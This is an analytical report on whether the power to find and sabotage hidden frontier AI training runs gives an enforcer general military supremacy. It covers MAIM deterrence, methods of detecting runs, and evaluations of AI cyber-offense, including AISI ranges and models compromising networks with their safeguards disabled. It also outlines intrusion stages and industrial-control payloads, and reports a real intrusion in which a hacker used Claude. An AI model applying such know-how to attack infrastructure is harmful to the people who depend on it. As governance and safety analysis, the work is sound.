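# Whether the ability to disable rival AI projects amounts to general military supremacy

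## What stopping a hidden AI project involves, and why it looks like supremacy

Several plans for managing the arrival of very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) would allow one project to work on the most capable systems and forbid everyone else from doing so. Someone would then have to find and stop the projects that continue in secret. Critics reply that an actor able to stop a project in a country that wants to keep it could also cripple that country's armed forces, economy or communications. They conclude that the enforcer would become a hegemon, whatever its legal mandate permits. This inference is the supremacy argument. If it holds, nobody can restrict AI by force without also creating a power that can dictate to every state.

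In this report, the sanctioned project is the one the rules permit. The enforcer is whoever finds and stops hidden projects, whether a state, a coalition or an international body. The enforcer's disabling capability is its ability to find a rival project and stop it without the owner's consent.

These plans stem from fear of artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical AI that would far outperform people at almost every cognitive task. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways governments might respond to its approach. Barnett and Scher, who work at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the present course will probably end in catastrophe. They favour a Halt, a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI backed by monitoring. In another scenario, the US National Project, the American government races ahead and takes control of AI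 development everywhere. Both would impose a prohibition on some states that may not want it. So would older proposals for an international AI monopoly and for a "pivotal act", in which one developer uses its AI to shut down all the others.

### What a frontier training run takes

An AI model gets its abilities from training, in which computers repeatedly pass huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjust its internal numbers to improve its output. A frontier training run trains a model at or near the best in the world. Companies use hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) for such a run, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Each of these specialised chips does trillions of calculations a second. The chips sit in datacentres, which are warehouse-like buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling.

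Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and $490 million. By Epoch AI's figures, xAI's Colossus 1 site had the computing power of about 200,000 H100s in early 2025. The training would have occupied that whole site for about 51 days and drawn about 250 megawatts continuously. Sites have grown quickly since. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest, which Amazon and Anthropic run at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, compared with an average draw of about 800 megawatts for the whole city of San Diego. Such sites cost tens of billions of dollars to build, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and the largest go from empty land to operation in under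 two years, according to its *AI data centers*.

The final training run comes at the end of the work. Epoch AI finds that companies use many times as much computing on experiments, dead ends and models they never release as they do on that run. Researchers and engineers have to plan all of this work and keep the machines running. A saboteur can therefore target chips, buildings, electricity, software, data or people, and usually has months to do it.

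A hidden training run is the training of a frontier model that its owner conceals from a regime that forbids it. Unlike most laws, a limit on frontier AI may not survive a few undetected violations, because one could lead to what Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call an intelligence recursion, meaning AI research carried out entirely by AI systems. They think a state that got this far could leap to ASI, far ahead of its rivals, in which case one successful violation would defeat the whole arrangement. They also doubt that wary rivals would agree to a halt unless somebody could detect and stop violations. How much warning the enforcer would get is disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years between the start of a recursion and ASI, while David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, has argued that a recursion could run its course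 in days or weeks.

The size of a frontier training run does not rule out cheating either. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, a tenth the size of Colossus 1, could do the computation used to train Grok 4 in about seventeen months at the same efficiency. That would be far too slow in an open race, but under a halt a cheat could take that long because its rivals would have stopped advancing.

### The ladder of sabotage

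*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a series of escalating steps a state might take to stop a rival's project as it nears ASI. The first is espionage, to learn where the project is and how far it has got. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly spoil the data, the model or the training process, so that the finished system performs poorly and its owner may not know why. If that fails, the state can turn to overt cyberattacks, for instance on a datacentre's cooling or on nearby power plants. The next step is physical strikes on datacentres or their power plants. The last is broader hostilities, in which the attacker threatens targets unrelated to AI.

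The three expect great powers to hold these threats over one another. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each power is deterred from seeking AI dominance because it expects rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence relies on punishment after an attack. Under MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja explain, a state acts preemptively, sabotaging a rival's project whenever it sees the project as an imminent threat. MAIM can therefore deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

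Hendrycks and Khoja think that today's AI projects are very vulnerable to sabotage. Frontier datacentres are so large and give off so much heat that their owners cannot easily bury them. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years, and a company that tried to fix all these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors. These points are reasonable for large, visible commercial projects, but they apply poorly to a hidden one. A smaller cluster is easier to bury, its guards have known from the start what threats to expect, and blocking chip supplies does little to an owner who already has the chips. The enforcer may well have to escalate further to stop a hidden project than a rival would to stop a visible one.

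As a state escalates, the tools it uses to stop a rival's project become less specific to AI. Corrupting a training run targets the project itself, but a cyberattack on a power plant may black out a town along with the datacentre, and the attacker could use the same skills against a plant that serves no datacentre. Physical strikes overlap even more clearly with general military power. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme, and bombers that can reach a guarded enrichment plant can also reach a refinery. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), defends limited military action against a state that refuses to comply with a worldwide ban, and even war if that state escalates.

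Others doubt that states could or would go so far. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would stop a rival project. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they accept that either might risk nuclear war to keep the other from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

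### Two grades of supremacy

General military supremacy means the ability to defeat or paralyse any state across many kinds of target. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang name two grades of it. Subnuclear dominance is the ability to subdue other states while their nuclear deterrents still work. Such a state could ground a rival's air force and shut its ports, but it would still have to fear the missiles on the rival's submarines. Strategic monopoly is complete dominance, in which no rival can retaliate effectively even with nuclear weapons. It would require something like a way to find every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or a missile defence that lets nothing through. Rendall and colleagues describe a decisive advantage from ASI as a move from anarchy to hierarchy. In international relations, anarchy means only that no authority stands above states.

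Selective sabotage is much more limited than either. It ruins a training run or the machines it needs, but leaves the victim's army, economy and missiles intact.

Writers often use the term "decisive strategic advantage" instead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains this as superiority sufficient for unilateral military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. It describes the view that the first state to build ASI will dominate all others, and on that view the winner could use its advantage to stop every other AI programme by force or threat. It is hard to dispute that a state with such supremacy could stop AI projects. The supremacy argument makes the reverse inference, that a state able to stop AI projects has supremacy, and this needs separate support. Saboteurs, for example, have often blown up bridges in countries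 they could not have conquered. Barnett and Scher also distinguish a lead in AI from a decisive advantage, and they list turning the first into the second among the hard tasks facing a US National Project.

### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises.

1. To stop a hidden run in an unwilling state, the enforcer must find it and disable it without that state's consent.
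2. The means that achieve this also work on other targets.
3. They work at the scale of a whole state, and they work despite retaliation.
4. The power to do such damage gives the power to command.
5. No mandate and no technical limit removes that power.

If all five hold, the enforcer has general military supremacy. But some are more plausible than others, and different kinds of evidence apply to each.

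Premise 1 is close to a definition, but it assumes that an enforcer can find a run that a capable state is trying to hide. An enforcer that cannot find its target cannot disable it. If detection depends on the host letting inspectors in, the host can take away much of the enforcer's power by shutting them out. Premise 2 depends on how far skill at breaking into and wrecking datacentres carries over to power grids, banks and weapons, which use different equipment and software.

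Premise 3's claim about scale depends on how much damage cyberattacks can do to a country and how long the damage lasts. Its claim about retaliation depends on what happens when the enforcer turns to air strikes, or when its target has nuclear weapons. The two grades of supremacy differ in which responses the enforcer can withstand. An enforcer that can survive every response short of a nuclear one has subnuclear dominance at best. To have a strategic monopoly, it must also be able to blunt a nuclear response.

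Premise 4 is about coercion, and the natural test is the record of states that could hurt an opponent and still failed to get their way. Premise 5 is partly about law and institutions, because it depends on whether a mandate changes what an enforcer is able to do or only what it is allowed to do. It is also partly about engineering, since somebody might build weapons or AI models that can attack only one kind of target, or build controls into AI chips before they are sold. Chip controls would also matter for premise 1, because a state that buys chips with a lock already inside them has in a sense consented in advance, and the enforcer may never need to break in.

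### Mutual vulnerability

MAIM gives a reason to doubt that the ability to disable rival AI projects amounts to supremacy. If MAIM describes the world correctly, the United States and China can each wreck the other's frontier project. Two states cannot each be supreme over the other, so a disabling capability that several powers hold at once falls short of supremacy.

The objection defeats the simple form of the argument and leaves only a narrower claim about an enforcer that can disable others and that nobody can disable in return. How likely such an enforcer is depends on how long rivals remain able to disable one another's projects, and even sympathetic writers do not expect that to last by itself. Barnett and Scher point out that this kind of standoff needs security within a narrow range, strong enough to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing the AI but weak enough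 for rival states to observe the project and interfere with it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect large, state-backed projects to be much better protected than today's. If these projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile attack alone, which they call dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja also see the problem, and advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could read as a drastic escalation. They hope that MAIM will give states some years to build something more stable.

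A plan with one sanctioned project pushes strongly in the opposite direction. Its sponsors would want to protect the project as well as they could, since a thief who copied its model would spread exactly what the regime exists to contain. They could also use the most capable AI in the world to defend it, and if the rules held, no rival would have a comparable system to attack it with. One-sidedness is therefore close to a design goal of such plans. It is much less so under a Halt that stops frontier work everywhere, where the enforcer has no lead in AI and must rely on the spies, hackers and aircraft that states already have.

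Even if the enforcer's own AI project is fully protected, a nuclear-armed state can still threaten the enforcer's cities. Until something neutralises those nuclear weapons too, a one-sided ability to disable AI projects can yield at most subnuclear dominance.

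## Finding hidden training runs

Some methods of looking for a hidden training run reveal little except AI chips, while others also reveal information about a country's ministries, companies and command posts. An enforcer that can rely on the narrower methods threatens other states much less than one that needs the broader ones.

### Chips

Very few companies can make the chips a frontier training run needs. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and that only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a handful of plants could therefore record each new chip and follow it to a registered datacentre. Koopmanschap and Barten think that this would work with today's supply chain and that nobody can yet build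 a secret factory for frontier chips.

The weak point in finding hidden training runs is the chips that companies have already sold. By Epoch AI's count, which Koopmanschap and Barten use, researchers can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, but about a million would remain unaccounted for. That would be enough for fifty clusters of 20,000 chips, though many small owners probably hold them. A state that expects a ban can also stockpile chips beforehand.

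A chip registry lists who owns AI computing power and where it is. This information is commercially sensitive, but the enforcer would learn almost nothing from it about how a country runs its army or its banks. The main exception is that a complete registry would have to include the AI chips that armed forces and intelligence agencies own.

### Electricity, heat and satellite images

Analysts search satellite images for a datacentre's cooling equipment, and for the rows of backup generators and the substation described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. This works well for a large site that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (updated in September 2026) uses images and regulatory filings to estimate that one Nebraska site has the computing power of 199,000 H100s, draws 237 megawatts and cost $9 billion. But its claim that Google DeepMind uses the site is only a guess. Images show the building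 and its equipment, but not what the chips are computing.

Smaller sites also have fainter outward signs. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | What shows from outside | Similar sites worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 datacentres of this size or larger |
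| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 datacentres of this size or larger |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 datacentres of this size or larger, and millions of other commercial customers with similar loads |

An image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 found every datacentre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the only four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this one piece of open research. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the limit assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think searchers cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

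Electricity records offer another clue, because a datacentre draws a nearly constant load day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and many factories. A state can also keep a site off the grid. Scher and Thiergart estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much.

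*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers an extreme case, a cluster hidden on the seabed. In most coastal waters, the heat from 100,000 H100-equivalents at a depth of 35 metres would disperse before it showed at the surface. An underwater microphone would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres to hear the cluster, which generally means inside the host's territorial sea. Even then, its electrical hum would resemble that of a wind farm or a ship's generator.

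Construction would be much easier to spot, because perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Repairs would also draw attention. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, and technicians often have to fix such faults by hand. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would do better to hide the hardware in a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building. They also point out that satellites would miss any cable laid before monitoring began.

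Satellites can photograph harbours, airfields and missile launchers as easily as datacentres, but states have tolerated this for decades, and photographs don't give anyone access to a building. Electricity records would give the enforcer a list of large customers, but if the utility refuses to hand them over, the enforcer may have to break into the utility's network, where it can also learn how the grid works.

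### Staff and informers

Relatively few people know how to train a frontier model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred are critical to frontier work. An intelligence service can notice when these researchers stop publishing, change employers or move somewhere unexpected. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also suggests searching financial records for signs of hiring or chip rental, interviewing researchers and those close to them, and running stings in which an agent recruits for a fictitious secret project. A state can respond by giving its researchers cover jobs or by training people unknown to foreign intelligence services. A secret project would also need fewer people if AI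 systems did most of the research.

An unhappy engineer can expose a training site that satellites could not identify. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think whistleblower programmes could work even if a developer spread its training over many small clusters. But small sites employ few people, so the state can watch them closely. Informers can also be wrong. A 2004 British inquiry, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites as a guide to how agencies have hunted for secret weapons programmes, cast doubt on a high proportion of Britain's human sources on Iraq.

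Tracking AI researchers intrudes on their privacy but reveals little about the rest of the state. How much an informer can reveal depends on their job. A technician may know about only one building, while a defence ministry official will know about much besides AI.

### Intercepted communications and network intrusion

Signals intelligence is the collection of other people's communications and electronic emissions. An intercepted message might mention a chip order or a dispute over a site's electricity supply. Someone who broke into a datacentre's network could learn more by reading the training logs, which would show what the chips are doing. Otherwise, finding that out takes an inspector or an informer inside the site.

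The owner of a training run can defend it by isolating it. Once the training data is inside, a run at a single site needs little contact with the outside world, so the owner can disconnect it from the internet and send messages by courier. The enforcer would then need an insider or tampered equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the size at which these methods fail, and say only that concealment can suppress the signals they depend on.

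An enforcer looking for an unknown project also does not know where to listen. The project might leave traces in the ministry that allocates its electricity, the bank that pays its contractors or the army unit that guards it. To have a good chance of finding them, the enforcer needs continuing access to all such institutions in every state that might cheat. That access would also reveal troop movements, trade negotiations and companies' plans, so this search method supports the supremacy argument more than any other.

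### Forty innocent facilities

Suppose a country has 2,000 industrial sites large enough to conceal a cluster, and 2 of them do. The enforcer's detector catches 95% of real clusters and wrongly flags 2% of innocent sites. On average, it will flag 1.9 of the 2 clusters and about 40 of the 1,998 innocent sites. Fewer than 5% of the flagged sites contain a cluster, so the enforcer has to inspect about 40 innocent sites, which could include an arms factory or a military communications centre.

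A second test with the same error rates would cut the list to about 1.8 real clusters and 0.8 innocent sites, if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. In practice the mistakes often overlap, since a cryptocurrency mine looks suspicious in both satellite images and electricity records. A second test also raises the chance of missing at least one of the two real clusters, from about 10% to nearly 19%, which is a lot if a single hidden run could defeat the whole regime.

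The surest second test is to look inside the suspected site. Inspectors can visit if the host consents. Otherwise, the enforcer has to send agents or break into computer networks, mostly at places that have nothing to do with AI.

### How inspection access can serve an attack

In computer security, access is the way into a system, and the payload is the code that does the damage there. Inspecting a site covertly takes much the same steps as attacking it. An intruder has to get past the site's defences, map its network, often gain an administrator's privileges, and stay unnoticed long enough to see what the machines do.

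If the enforcer breaks into a suspicious site and finds an aluminium smelter, it still has good reason to keep its access, because the owner could install a cluster there next year. If the enforcer later goes to war with the smelter's country, it already has a way in and only needs to add a payload. An owner who discovers the intrusion cannot reliably tell an inspection from preparation for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that national security agencies already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it.

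Access does not guarantee a successful attack. The owner may fix the vulnerability or replace the system, and a foothold on office computers may not give access to the furnaces. Writing a payload that wrecks a smelter is a separate task, sometimes harder than gaining access. Even so, an enforcer that searches in this way would collect footholds in civilian and military networks, even if its only aim was to find AI projects.

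### Can rivals see superintelligence coming?

Deterrence under MAIM depends on states knowing when a rival is close enough to superintelligence to justify sabotage. Jason Ross Arnold doubts they can know this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Chips and datacentres are easy to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms and data. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its US counterparts. Arnold adds that a breakthrough may come too quickly for spies to report, and that the work may be spread over many laboratories. Spying could also raise tensions, since a state that watches a rival's project closely may steal from it.

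Mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one could be disastrous, and so could missing a dangerous one. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence and attacks. The United States might instead overlook a new type of model and find itself facing an unmatched power.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They think an intelligence recursion would be slow enough for rivals to react, and they expect agreed inspections to eventually supplement spying. The first point is a fair defence of MAIM, but it does not help an enforcer find a hidden training run.

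In one respect, though, a ban would be easier to enforce than MAIM. A state practising MAIM has to judge how far a visible project has progressed, whereas a state enforcing a ban only has to show that a forbidden project exists. Scher and colleagues apply this principle in their draft agreement, which presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. Arnold's worry about algorithms still applies, because better algorithms would make the forbidden project smaller.

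### Smaller and scattered runs

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train today would take 100 in a little over four years. Chips also become about 1.6 times more efficient each year, according to Scher and Thiergart. If both trends continued, the power needed to train the model would fall a hundredfold in about three years, and the enforcer would have to find a container instead of a conspicuous building. Scher and colleagues propose banning the relevant research partly because a ban would slow this down.

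A developer can also divide one run among many sites. Baker and colleagues say that as this approach becomes more successful, it gets harder to find clusters by looking for large sites. They think whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still work. Dividing a run also risks exposure, since more people learn the secret and the sites have to exchange data, which an eavesdropper may notice. But as runs become smaller and more spread out, satellite images become less useful and the enforcer has to rely more on informers and network intrusion. If the state being searched is unwilling, these methods would reveal more and more information that has nothing to do with AI.

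### Search by consent

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an agreement meant to avoid much of this by having states declare their chips. Within 120 days, each member would register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000, and place it in a declared facility. Members would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would monitor how the chips are used. The agreement would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the higher one.

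To find what members fail to declare, the draft provides for interviews with researchers and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. It also allows challenge inspections, in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. A country would face at most 20 of these a year, so checking the 42 sites in the illustration would take more than two years. The United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory.

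If that happened, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services. The draft allows this by letting members use "national technical means", a term from Cold War treaties for monitoring a rival from outside. Here the term covers cyber and signals intelligence as well as satellites. The agreement's technical body would also have to give the United States and China everything it learns, unfiltered. The two strongest members would therefore keep the broadest methods of search even if every state joined, although the draft requires them to respect international law.

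Registration would still make a large difference. Scher and colleagues say that chips gathered in known places are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary". An enforcer with a register of these places would know where to strike without searching the country, but the register would show it very little besides AI datacentres.

States that refuse to join would provide no register and admit no inspectors. Under the draft, members would not sell these states AI chips or chipmaking machines, and would be encouraged to help monitor them. That might be enough for a small country with few chips, because it would have to smuggle in the chips for any sizeable cluster. A large country with its own chip industry could do without imports. It could hide a site underground, generate the power itself and keep its researchers under guard. Satellites and defectors might still expose the site. Otherwise,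 the enforcer would have to break into the country's ministries, utilities and military networks to find it.

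## Whether skill at sabotaging datacentres carries over to other targets

An enforcer that has found a hidden training run, but will not bomb the site and has no insider there, needs a cyberattack to stop the run. The supremacy argument assumes that anyone who can break into a guarded datacentre and wreck it can do the same to a power grid or a bank. Part of the work carries over, because organisations of every kind use the same operating systems, network equipment and login systems, but the rest depends on understanding particular machines.

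### The stages of a cyber operation

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, divides an attack into seven stages. The attacker scouts the target, gets in, secures a foothold, steals credentials such as passwords, gains higher privileges, moves to other machines and finally takes control of the network. A spy can stop there, but a saboteur still needs a payload and may have to stay hidden until it is time to use it.

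Moving through a network takes the most general skills. Most large organisations use Active Directory, Microsoft's system for controlling who may log in to which machines, so an intruder who can gain an administrator's rights at one company can use much the same methods at another. Getting in often takes only a stolen password or an unpatched server. A newly found software flaw helps only against targets that run that software, which may be many organisations or a single factory.

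Scouting skills partly carry over from one target to another. Anyone with access can list the machines on a network, but working out which ones matter takes some knowledge of the business. Staying hidden depends mostly on how closely the owner is watching and on whether the intruder knows what normal activity looks like there.

The payload usually requires the most specialised knowledge, but how specialised depends on what the enforcer wants to do to the training run. Erasing the servers would take much the same code as erasing a bank's. Shutting down the cooling would take skill with industrial control systems, which is also useful against factories and power stations. Quietly corrupting the training would take an expert in machine learning, whose knowledge would be nearly useless against a power grid. An enforcer could therefore choose a payload with few other uses, but would still need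 general skills to deliver it.

### Datacentres, grids, banks, telephone networks and weapons

| Target | What it shares with an AI datacentre | What an attacker would have to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Office computers, industrial controllers, transformers and switchgear | How operators balance supply and demand, how protective equipment reacts, and old machinery from many makers |
| Bank | Servers, databases, login systems, and cooling and backup power in its own datacentres | Payment and ledger software, cross-checks between banks, and backups |
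| Telecoms network | Servers, routers, fibre links, cooling and backup power | Specialised switching equipment and the software that directs calls and data |
| Weapons system | Some chips and commercial software, and the office networks of its manufacturer | Custom and often secret hardware and software, with few or no outside connections |

Outside ordinary computing, datacentres have most in common with other targets in their industrial control systems. These systems use programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that operate equipment such as circuit breakers and valves. AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, describes them as ubiquitous in energy, banking, communications and transport. An enforcer that can take over one make of controller in a datacentre's cooling plant may find the same make in an electricity substation, but the program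 on it and the machinery around it will differ. Opening a breaker at a datacentre cuts power to the servers, while the effect of opening one on a grid depends on how the current reroutes through the remaining lines and how quickly the operators respond.

An attacker could also get in through shared suppliers. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, say that American datacentres rely on Chinese-made components, many of which are open to tampering for surveillance or sabotage, and that moving production home would take years. They are arguing for much tighter security, so they have reason to stress the danger. If the same manufacturers supply power companies, the Chinese government may have a way into those too. But this access depends on who makes the parts, so even an enforcer with the best AI in the world would not have it against a country that bought from its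 own factories.

Even when the methods carry over, they may do less damage elsewhere. A training cluster consists of thousands of nearly identical machines, so one security flaw may expose all of them. The machines also work in step, so a few failures can interrupt the whole run, as Meta found when it trained Llama 3. A national grid, by contrast, is spread over thousands of sites with equipment of different ages and makes, and engineers design it to keep running when a part fails.

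### Tests on simulated company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published some of the most useful evidence on transfer. In its simpler tests, a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. Success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model had completed an expert-level task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks a year later.

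A real attack strings many such tasks together. To test this, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from scouting to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model begins with access to the network and works alone, on a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. In May a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

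AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase each year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. The estimates are uncertain for the longest tasks because AISI had only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests could no longer measure its limit.

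The Last Ones was an easy target because it had weaknesses planted for the model to find and nobody defending it. AISI then spent five months on a much harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate domains for office work, management and research, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that guards each machine. The model gets no login credentials and has to gain administrative control of the research domain without any route planted by AISI.

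AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

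The result comes with several caveats. A misconfigured router gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' own protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users and no security team to notice the attack and respond. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. That matters a good deal for judging what criminals could do with the public versions, but very little here, since an enforcer would run its own model without safeguards. In The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". An enforcer would also have plenty of human experts, and a model steered by one might well do better.

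Zero Energy resembles an AI developer in being a company with a secret research network, but it consists of Windows systems, and training clusters mostly run Linux. In that respect the test is more informative about the office networks of banks, utilities and ministries than about the cluster itself. It does support the claim that general-purpose models can learn to attack many organisations. AISI notes that models' software-engineering ability has been doubling at a similar rate, every 4.2 months according to the research group METR, which suggests that cyber skill is growing out of general programming ability. If so, a sanctioned project would acquire much of its power to break into other countries' networks by having the best model, even if nobody had asked it to look for hidden training runs.

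### Flaws in real software

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" cyber capability, the level at which its own rules require the strongest safeguards. A model qualifies if it can find previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Neither condition is limited to a particular industry, so the threshold measures general ability.

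OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra attacked a widely used browser and the core of an operating system without any ideas from the company's experts. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. Against the operating system, it took 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI had given Astra the source code.

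The security company Irregular set Astra 226 tasks on real, off-the-shelf software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, and that Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser and a mobile phone. This is fairly direct evidence that one model can attack quite different products. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest tasks, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's designation, though the two companies may mean different things by "hardened", and OpenAI's test was generous in giving the model source code and up to 64 helper agents.

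Keeping its source code secret may not protect a target for long. In another OpenAI test, Astra had to work out what programs did from their finished versions alone. Some of the programs were firmware, the software built into devices. Given four tries, Astra fully solved 99.2% of the 262 problems, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The result is relevant to any unfamiliar equipment, provided the attacker can get a copy of its software.

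### Industrial plant and weapons

AISI has one published test of an attack on industrial machinery, a simulation called Cooling Tower. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes it as seven steps long. Mythos Preview failed the test in April because it got stuck on the ordinary computer network, so the failure did not show that it was bad at industrial control. The newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in May. That fits the idea that a lack of general skills had held the earlier version back, although a short simulation leaves out much of what protects a real plant.

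Models have also done well at analysing industrial systems. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that ranked in the top ten of more than 1,000 teams at a 48-hour industrial security contest. TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks* reports that during a real intrusion at a water utility, a hacker asked Claude to map the office network, and Claude identified an industrial control server as a valuable target without being told to look for one. Recognising such a server requires far less knowledge than damaging the equipment behind it.

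Attackers often fail at that last step. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that the few attacks that reach machinery differ from the rest because the attacker understood the machinery well enough to break it. An intruder at a food plant locked out the operators by changing a controller's password, which took no knowledge of the process that the controller ran. CSET's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an older analysis from a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that AI models of industrial processes would help advanced attackers fail less often but would not help less skilled ones. An enforcer would be an advanced attacker, able to employ engineers who know the machinery and to use AI to test its plans before trying them. It would still have to learn how each important plant works, which is a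 larger job for a whole country's infrastructure than for one datacentre.

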